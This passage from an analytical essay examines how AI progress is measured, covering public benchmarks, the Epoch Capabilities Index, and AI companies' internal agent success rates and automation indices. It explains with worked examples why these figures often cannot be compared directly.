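| GPT-5, first results | 23.3% |
| GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, later leaderboard | 41.8% |
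| GPT-5.2 | 29.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% |

GPT-5 appears twice, and its second score, 41.8%, is 18.5 points higher than its first, so almost a third of the 57-point rise came without a new model. Scale Labs ran some leaderboard entries with a cost cap and a 50-turn limit, and others with no cost cap and a 250-turn limit, so a larger budget may explain much of the difference. The second entry's higher reasoning effort may also have helped. If the series had started from 41.8%, the rise to 80.3% would have been 38.5 points.

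The newer GPT-5.2 scores 12 points below GPT-5 on the same leaderboard. GPT-5.2 probably wasn't that much worse at programming, and different run settings are a more plausible explanation. Scale Labs also used a different harness, mini-swe-agent, for the last three models in the table. Scale Labs' best score is still almost 19 points below the 80.3% that OpenAI reports without specifying the harness or budget.

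Models working under the same time limit can use very different numbers of tokens. Every task on Terminal-Bench 4.0 has an eight-hour limit, but Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, according to Terminal-Bench. Higher completion rates therefore don't necessarily mean cheaper work. Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that the price of AI per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, increased token use faster than token prices fell.

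Changing the tasks can alter a reported trend even when the new tasks are better. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the effect of its revised task suite as a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". The revision also changed the doubling times considerably.

The best remedy is to rerun the old models in the new setup. This removes differences in tasks, grader, harness and budget, but not in contamination. A model trained after a benchmark came out may have learned from the published tasks, which an earlier model can't have done, though both may have seen the original code. On public tasks, this gives newer models an advantage that is likely to grow.

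Companies can also train models for the kind of work that a benchmark measures. This may produce real skill, but the skill may not extend far beyond that work. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared four measures of progress. Three had sped up around the time reasoning models appeared: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and Epoch's own general index. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies can use those checks to reward models in training.

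The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setup that companies haven't focused on in training. The lack of acceleration is what one would expect if targeted training caused much of the speedup on the other measures. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

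A company also chooses which results to announce. Suppose a new model gains 5 points on average across 20 benchmarks, and the gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the company announces only the five largest gains, they will average about 8.6 points. The announcement would then overstate the model's average gain even if every published score were accurate. Readers can guard against this by checking whether the company reports the same benchmarks from one release to the next, including those on which the model did badly.

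### When a benchmark is full

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Its makers or users then usually move to a harder benchmark, and scores drop, as Claude Fable 5's did between Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3.0.

The plateau in the older scores can hide large differences between models. Fable 5 was 9 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 on version 2.1 and 19 points ahead on version 3.0. The older version had too few tasks left that could distinguish the models, so someone who looked only at its scores could have concluded that models were barely improving.

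The low starting score on a new benchmark isn't a good baseline, because benchmark makers often choose tasks that current models fail, and some of those failures are due to chance. For example, a model might have a 50% chance of completing each of 200 tasks. If the makers run it once on each task and keep the roughly 100 it fails, its official score will be 0%, but it would score about 50% on a second run. Makers can reduce this effect by running each task many times before selection and by running the models again on the selected tasks.

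Even without such luck, scores on tasks chosen this way can rise quickly, as they have on Terminal-Bench-Science. If companies drop each benchmark when its scores flatten and switch to a new one with low scores, their announcements will keep showing steep rises whether or not progress is accelerating.

The Terminal-Bench team now prefers updating the benchmark frequently to occasionally releasing a new one, partly because new benchmarks are so difficult to build. This should make scores drop less with each version, but scores from different versions still don't form one continuous series.

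### Joining benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around some of these problems by placing models that took different tests on one scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an index based on nearly 40 benchmarks. To join them, Epoch needs some models that took more than one, as in this invented example:

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
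|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | – | 50% |

B is better than A on the old benchmark, and C is better than B on the new one. So C should also be better than A, though they never took the same test. To estimate by how much, an index can use a formula much like METR's:

predicted score = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply scores on it rise with ability. If a is 1 for both benchmarks, then B is 2 units above A and C is 2 units above B. That puts C 4 units above A, so it should score about 98% on the old benchmark. This estimate assumes that B's scores on both benchmarks reflect its ability. If B had memorised answers to the old benchmark, B and C would both look too far ahead of A. One model with a misleading score matters less when many models have taken both benchmarks.

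The units of θ are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is a twentieth of the difference between those two models, and a score of 150 doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than a model at 130.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which is 70% of that distance. How much this raises the score on a particular benchmark depends on the benchmark's difficulty and on *a*. If 14 points multiplied the odds of success on some benchmark by four, a line of models could go from 20% to 50% in the first year, to 80% in the second and to 94% in the third. The index can therefore grow steadily while scores on the benchmarks behind it rise quickly and then level off.

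The figure of 15 points a year comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which uses older data and compares progress before and after April 2024. By that method, the rate nearly doubled, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The newer analysis compares types of model instead, and gives 14 points a year for reasoning models, more than double the 6 for other models. On its trend lines, reasoning models also started almost 5 points ahead, so part of the gain was a one-off jump.

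According to the essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR had tested. Fourteen points would then be nearly three doublings. This rule of thumb may not hold for later models.

OpenAI tracks its own version of the index. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says scores on that version have grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The shorter period explains part of the difference from Epoch's figure of 14 points a year, since Epoch's public scores rose at almost 15 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

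In Epoch's data from 1 September 2026, Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out later but scored about a point lower. The trend line still rose to 164.5 by mid-August because Epoch fits it only to models that set a record on release, so a pause in progress doesn't affect the line until the next record. The line reaches about 170 at the end of 2026, and Epoch's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model released then is 166 to 176.

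Small differences between models mean little at this level of uncertainty, and models with fewer results can be much harder to place. Qwen3-Max scores 143.8, but its interval runs from 140.5 to 157.8, a range wider than a year of progress at the frontier. Epoch has since changed how it calculates the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Scores from before and after the change shouldn't go into the same trend without recalculation.

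An index can also rank models well but measure the distances between them badly, which makes it unreliable for measuring the speed of progress. Zhu built a separate index from 4,605 benchmark scores and used it to adjust AI prices for quality. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the order of the models (0.998, where 1 means no change). But it changed the estimated rate of price decline by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a main estimate of 0.73.

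An index that combines many benchmarks still misses abilities that none of them test. Epoch warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that is harder to check automatically. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a similar concern from METR, that Anthropic's internal index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores.

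## How AI companies measure success on their own work

AI companies' staff use agents every day, so the companies can see how agents perform on work that somebody needs done. Some of the figures they publish come from a private test that a company repeats with each new model. Others are success rates on real sessions or tasks, or estimates of how much of the company's research an AI leads. Success rates and these estimates can move in opposite directions, because a success rate covers only the work that people chose to give an agent, while the estimate covers all of the research.

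### A private test that stays the same

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the task mentioned earlier, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

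The speedup multiples are not proportional to the time saved. If the original code takes 100 minutes to run, Opus 4's version takes 33, the researcher's takes 25 and Mythos Preview's takes just under 2. Opus 4's version saves 67 minutes, and going from a 3-times to a 52-times speedup saves another 31.

Anthropic warns that the result isn't a real-world training speed-up. How much the code speeds up depends heavily on how inefficient it was at the start. One repair to badly inefficient code might make it ten times as fast, but engineers have probably already made such repairs to the code that trains a company's best models. Running the code is also only part of a research project. If running the code took up 60% of the project's time, making the code 52 times as fast would make the whole project only about 2.4 times as fast.

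Anthropic considers the comparisons between models, and with a skilled person, more informative than the multiple itself. The comparison between models is the stronger one because the starting code and correctness checks stay the same, but Anthropic's essay omits the harness, time limit and token budget, which would make it more useful. The human figure shows how long a researcher needs to reach a multiple of 4, but not how far the same researcher would get in a month. The average can also hide large differences between attempts. Nine attempts with a multiple of 5 and one with a multiple of 475 would average 52, and outsiders can't see whether the actual results are similarly skewed.

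Anthropic made another fixed test from its researchers' past sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour before the session got back on track. It showed Claude models only the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the AI or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

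Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better, so this result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The 13-point improvement between models is also uncertain, because with 129 moments the margin of error is about 12 points, although comparing the models moment by moment might narrow it.

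### Anthropic's session success rate

Anthropic counts a Claude Code session on real work as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked and needed no corrections. Anthropic uses a Claude model to classify sessions this way.

Anthropic publishes separate success rates for trivial tasks, routine tasks, substantial tasks and open-ended problems. Open-ended problems have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. In one example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that was causing the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

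The essay doesn't specify whether people or a model sort the sessions into tiers, or whether the sorter knows how each session ended. Knowing the outcome could affect the rates, because a crash that Claude fixes in five minutes may look routine afterwards, while one it can't fix may look open-ended. If so, the sorter would leave some successes out of the open-ended tier, which would lower that tier's success rate.

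Claude's success rate on open-ended problems reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from about 26% six months earlier. Claude improved, but the people using it may also have learned which problems to give it. Anthropic notes that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations in the rate. Such changes could also produce a lasting trend.

Suppose that open-ended problems come in two kinds, crashes that an agent can reproduce and design questions that it can't test. The table shows what happens to the combined rate in three invented situations:

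| | Success on crashes | Success on design questions | Share of sessions about crashes | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90% | 30% | 20% | 42% |
| Same model, after users learn what to delegate | 90% | 30% | 70% | 72% |
| Better model, harder requests | 95% | 50% | 20% | 59% |

The rate rises by 30 points with no change in the model. It then falls by 13 points with a better model, because users trust that model with more of the design questions.

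Learning to delegate could explain all of Anthropic's 50-point gain only if the mix of problems had changed enormously. If the first model had solved 90% of the easier problems and 10% of the harder ones, easier problems would have made up a fifth of the tier when its success rate was 26%. For the same model to reach 76%, they would have to make up more than four-fifths. Such a large change in six months seems unlikely, and Anthropic's chart covers several new models, so better models probably account for much of the gain.

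In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

Anthropic could separate the two effects by giving new models old sessions, but a session is hard to replay because the user's second message depends on what the agent did after the first. The test with 129 moments avoids this problem by requiring only one step, but it doesn't show whether the model would have finished the job.

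### Success in 400,000 Claude Code sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses a different definition of success for Claude Code users in general. It covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and decided whether the user had succeeded, partly succeeded, failed, or had no clear goal, a measure Anthropic calls "judged success".

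For "verified success", the model also had to find at least one piece of hard evidence. This could be a passing set of tests, a saved code change that matched the work, or a message in which the user confirmed that the result was right. The two definitions give very different rates, as the study's results for users with different levels of expertise show:

| User's rated expertise in the task | Verified success | At least partial success |
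|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |

A session can succeed on either of Anthropic's two measures, verified success and the session success rate, without succeeding on the other. If a user corrects Claude twice and the tests then pass, the session can be a verified success, but it doesn't count as successful in the session success rate because Claude needed corrections. If Claude explains a program correctly and the user leaves without replying, the session can count as successful in the session success rate but lacks the evidence for verified success. The gap between 76% and roughly 30% therefore doesn't show that Claude is less useful to ordinary users than to Anthropic's staff.

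The study excludes sessions without a clear goal, which make up 7.7% of the sample. Counting them as failures would lower a verified success rate of 30% to about 28%. The study also excludes sessions with no human participant, although these are a substantial share of Claude Code's use.

Verified success requires evidence, which some users may be more likely to provide. In sessions that produced code, people in management had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic thinks this may reflect managers' skill at directing others, but they may also be more likely to tell Claude that they got what they wanted.

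The link between expertise and success could partly reflect how Claude measured expertise. Claude rated each user's expertise from the same transcript used to judge success, partly by checking whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went well could therefore make its user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions with similar work, value, subject, date and type of user, which rules out some other explanations for the link but not this one.

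In the same study, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic compared the tasks with freelance job postings and estimated that the average session's value rose by 27%. Users were evidently giving Claude different and more valuable work, so Claude could have improved even if its success rate had stayed constant.

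Anthropic checked some of the model's labels against automatic records. In more than 90% of sessions that the model labeled as creating or changing code, the records showed code changes. Anthropic couldn't check whether anyone later used the code.

### OpenAI's and Google's research tasks

OpenAI groups the tasks its researchers give to agents by how long they would take a person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that success rates generally rose between January and July across several of these groups. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out those the classifier marked as uncertain.

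Leaving out uncertain outcomes can greatly change the reported success rate. Suppose that 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and the classifier labels the other 40 uncertain. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

OpenAI also counted how often people intervened. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents had succeeded on 60% of all tasks of this length, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help.

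In the same post, OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Frequent interventions are consistent with the claim because the definition includes human direction, but they mean the system still needs a lot of supervision.

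OpenAI's second post with the main title *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents succeed without human intervention. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI had changed its method, so these figures don't continue the September series.

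The rates also vary greatly by type of work. The figures for technical questions and for building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and the others come from OpenAI's post.

| Task | Success without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
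| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The 25% completion rate for coding tasks in the last row counts only tasks that agents completed without help. The summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says that agents fail the other 75%, but they may have completed some of those tasks after a person stepped in.

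OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate to agents. According to its September post, agents spent most of their tokens on research and infrastructure code in January. By August, OpenAI had also seen notable growth in technical help and monitoring, which have the highest success rates in the table. If a third of all tasks moved from the last row of the table to the first, the combined rate would rise by 18 points without any improvement in the agents.

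That example probably exaggerates the effect on the published trend, because OpenAI compares tasks of similar length and the high rate for monitoring may come partly from short tasks. Researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level work over the same months, which could have lowered the rate. Outsiders can't tell which effect was larger without March success rates for each kind of task.

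Delegated work also grew quickly. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the average researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. The mix of tasks therefore probably changed over that period.

Google has published less. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* says the company included a chart similar to OpenAI's when it released Gemini Argon. Naam reads the chart as showing 80% success on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether Google's agents are improving.

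Naam puts the same 80% point for OpenAI at about 16 minutes, after adjusting OpenAI's success rates upward to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Benchmark makers try to remove such tasks, but people often assign them at work. The adjustment makes sense for measuring the model's ability, since failure on an impossible request is little evidence about that, but less so for measuring how much time researchers save, since they still lose time on the failed request.

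### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Success rates don't show how much of a company's work agents do. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure this for the company's own AI research and development. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, according to the index, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

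Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. In Anthropic's example, Claude finds the fault in a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and asks an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer makes the final decision, so a task that Claude leads isn't fully automated.

The index weights tasks by human working time, so one thirty-hour task counts as much as thirty one-hour tasks. It therefore depends heavily on how well Anthropic estimates the time for long tasks.

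Claude could have been writing a lot of code in February despite a score below 1%, because an engineer who plans a change and asks Claude to write each part is still leading the task. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The requirement to complete "most" of a task can also make progress look sudden. A small increase in Claude's share of a typical task, such as from 45% to 55%, could make many tasks meet the requirement at once.

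The denominators explain why the index can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates. OpenAI divides by the tasks that researchers delegated. Anthropic divides by all of its research and development work, including work that nobody gave to Claude. If every task that Claude completes counted as one it led, the relationship would be

share of work led = share of work delegated × success rate on that work

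with both shares and the success rate weighted by working time. A company that delegates 20% of its work and gets a 90% success rate has an index of 18%. If it later delegates 50%, including harder tasks, and the success rate drops to 60%, the index rises to 30%. A reader who saw only the success rate would think the agents had become worse, and a reader who saw only the index would miss how often they now fail.

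Claude also provides some of the ratings behind the index. If newer versions of Claude interpret "most" more generously, the index will rise even if the work hasn't changed. Anthropic could test for this by having a single version of Claude and people who know the projects both rate a sample of work from February and August.

### Staff estimates and outside checks

Companies also ask their staff how much agents help. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Infobae reported that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This result shows that the researchers value the model, but it doesn't measure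 how much more research they complete with it.

METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. By October, staff in informal Slack polls were estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

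METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers this share very uncertain. Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR says its own figure is higher because it includes results from unreleased models, which only a reviewer with access to internal data could have included.

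Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI contributes to research there mainly by assisting people, rather than by working fully autonomously. This is compatible with the index's 26%, since people still supervise the tasks that AI leads.

The public can't check much of METR's review, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up their research.

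*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. A company that can choose its measure, and change it between reports, can more easily publish figures that suit it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a range of measures to track instead. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than to people. A company could calculate this from its accounts, without using a model to judge whether any task succeeded.

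## Comparing internal results with public benchmarks

Claude succeeded in 76% of Anthropic's sessions on open-ended problems in May 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 completes about 65% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The two rates measure different work in different ways, so the higher internal rate doesn't show that Anthropic's problems are easier than the benchmark's tasks.

### What has to match

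Two completion rates are comparable only if they agree on seven points, and these two differ on all of them.

| | Anthropic's session success rate | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Population of tasks | Problems that come up in the staff's work | 66 tasks written by contributors |
| Selection | Staff decide what to give Claude | The team rejects faulty tasks and drops those that all current models solve |
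| Human help | A person writes the request and can reply, but a correction rules out success | None |
| Grader | A Claude model that classifies the session | Tests in a separate container |
| Harness and budget | Claude Code, for as long as the user lets it run | The evaluator's harness, for up to eight hours per task |
| Model version | Whichever Claude models the staff were using | One named model |
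| Abandoned work | Depends on how the judge treats an unfinished session | Running out of time normally counts as failure |

Human help can greatly change a completion rate. If an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks alone and another 30 after one correction, its rate is 40% or 70%, depending on whether the corrected tasks count. Anthropic's session success rate and OpenAI's November figures count only work done without such help, which makes them more like benchmark scores. But people also help agents without correcting them, such as by naming the right file in their first message.

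Benchmark runs are rarely abandoned, because the agent keeps going until it submits or reaches a limit. At work, people abandon sessions because the agent is getting nowhere or because they've been called to a meeting. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 sessions succeed, 20 fail and people abandon the other 20. The success rate is 75% if the company leaves out the abandoned sessions and 60% if it counts them as failures.

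Agent budgets inside AI companies can also be far larger than those on benchmarks. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that by the middle of that month, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. If a researcher gives the same job to four agents and keeps the best result, the success rate is closer to pass@4 than to a single-attempt rate.

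The model may also differ, because staff often have models that the public can't use. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) summarises a METR report on frontier AI in February and March 2026. METR put the 80% time horizon of the best public models at about 1.5 hours and judged that companies' best internal models were probably at 3 to 4 hours. The choice of model alone could therefore at least double the horizon.

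### How the same agent can score 76% and 40%

Suppose an agent repairs configuration faults 88% of the time, because it can rerun the program to check whether the fault is gone. It succeeds at redesigning part of a program only 28% of the time. Staff at a company mostly give it configuration faults, while a benchmark's makers mostly choose redesigns because they want hard tasks.

| | Success rate | Tasks per 100 in use | Successes in use | Tasks per 100 on the benchmark | Successes on the benchmark |
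|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration faults | 88% | 80 | 70.4 | 20 | 17.6 |
| Redesigns | 28% | 20 | 5.6 | 80 | 22.4 |
| Total | – | 100 | 76 | 100 | 40 |

The agent, grader, harness and budget are the same in both columns, and both totals are correct. The 36-point difference comes entirely from the mix of tasks.

The benchmark score alone is a poor guide to the agent's success rate in use. An agent could also score 40% on this benchmark by repairing every configuration fault and completing 25% of the redesigns, or by repairing no configuration faults and completing half of the redesigns. The first agent would succeed 85% of the time in use, and the second 10%. With a separate success rate for each kind of job, anyone could calculate the overall rate for any mix of jobs.

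The gap between the two kinds of job in this example is realistic. OpenAI's rates for different kinds of research task range from 25% to 79%, a gap almost as wide.

### When a company runs a public benchmark itself

A company can also run a public benchmark on its own computers. The tasks and tests are then the same for everyone, but the company still controls the harness, the hardware, the model's settings and the number of runs.

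Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, got 60% in its own run. A reader might suspect that Anthropic scored Astra too low, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has little reason to look for the setup in which Astra does best.

The 2.1-point difference is too small to support that suspicion. On 66 tasks, it amounts to about 1.4 tasks per run. If an agent's success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks, as Miller assumes, two evaluators who each ran every task five times could easily differ by up to 6 points by chance. Small differences in setup could also produce a 2.1-point gap.

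The choice between the two Astra scores still matters for close comparisons. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8%, which is 6.9 points above Anthropic's figure for Astra and 4.8 points above Artificial Analysis's. It is safer to take both models' scores from one evaluator that used the same settings.

Public benchmarks make independent comparison much easier than internal sessions do. Artificial Analysis could test Astra on the same public tasks without asking Anthropic for anything, but nobody outside Anthropic can test a model on the sessions behind its 76% result.

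### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

In November 2026, Naam used companies' internal data to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what agents can do at work. He estimated the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time as 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates derived from the chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argued that the real task length was growing far more slowly than the chart implied, so the gap was widening.

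Naam's explanation is that benchmark makers need tasks a program can mark as passed or failed, which favours tidy tasks over messy ones. METR's newer results give this some support. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

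But the size of Naam's gap depends on several choices. METR didn't measure the benchmark lengths in his comparison. He estimated them by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, using the rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling. Multiplying out his ratios gives about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google. The highest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI's staff were using in October, so that ratio probably understates the gap, while an error in the conversion could overstate it.

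METR and OpenAI also define task length differently. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's lengths are estimates of the human work required. If those estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task that METR would call ten hours long might count as one hour at OpenAI. Adjusting for a factor of ten would leave gaps of about 3.3 and 4.1 times, or roughly two doublings. But ten is the top of the range, so the real adjustment may well be smaller.

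Success is harder to compare because METR mostly relies on automatic grading, while OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether an agent finished real work without intervention. METR's grading may be too generous on long tasks. Metavert reports that on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes. Overly generous grading would make METR's horizons too long, which fits Naam's argument.

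Both measures exclude human help, but an OpenAI researcher who steps in after ten minutes may be interrupting an agent that would have recovered by itself. OpenAI would count that as a failure to work autonomously, whereas METR would have let the agent continue, so this difference makes OpenAI's agents look worse. OpenAI's researchers also choose which jobs to delegate and presumably avoid those they expect an agent to get wrong, which makes the agents look better. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

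Impossible tasks have a particularly strong effect at an 80% success rate. If 10% of tasks can't be done, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which means odds of 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Naam's upward adjustment of OpenAI's results allows for this, and he finds that uncertainty about the adjustment hardly affects his overall conclusions. But the right adjustment depends on how common such tasks are, which is hard to know from outside.

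### Whether agents at work are improving more slowly

Naam bases his claim about slower growth on the 80% level, and OpenAI's published rates suggest that this choice matters a great deal. Someone can fit METR's formula to the March and October rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours by treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. This gives the following task lengths:

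| Success rate | March | October | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At a 50% success rate, task length doubled about every five months, slightly slower than the four months usually given for METR's chart. At 80% it hardly grew, so the same data can support Naam's claim or largely contradict it, depending on the success rate used.

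This is a rough calculation from two rates per month. The October length for 50% falls within the range of the data, but the other three lengths fall below it, with the 80% lengths furthest away. The October length for 80% happens to match Naam's 16 minutes, though only his figure includes an upward adjustment. OpenAI's caution about changes in what researchers delegate also applies, so even the five-month doubling time may not describe the agents themselves.

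In METR's data, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, according to Metavert. If they are diverging inside OpenAI, agents may be getting better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones. Bad requests and faulty tools could cause this, because a better model can't fix either. That would limit how useful agents are, but it wouldn't mean their ability had stopped growing.

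Naam makes a good case against reading METR's hours as the length of job an agent can reliably do at an AI company. His 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are much less well supported, because they combine an extrapolated benchmark result with different definitions of length and success. His strongest comparison, an overestimate of more than 100 times, concerns a forecast, the original *AI 2027* scenario, rather than a benchmark result.

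### METR's investigation of Anthropic

An outsider with access to a company's data can avoid some of these problems. METR had such access during its review of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's report appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, and the newsletter thezvi quotes long passages of it in English.

METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This finding is based on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's plainer statement that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before.

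METR's overall judgment was slightly more cautious. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The confidence interval reflects only uncertainty in the index, while METR's wider range also reflects doubts about what the index measures.

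The unreleased models that raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 included three recent ones, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Thezvi adds that public models alone could support another interpretation, in which progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

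These comparisons need to use the same type of date for every model. A company may release a model months after training it, so a trend that dated public models by release and internal ones by the end of training would make recent progress look faster than it was.

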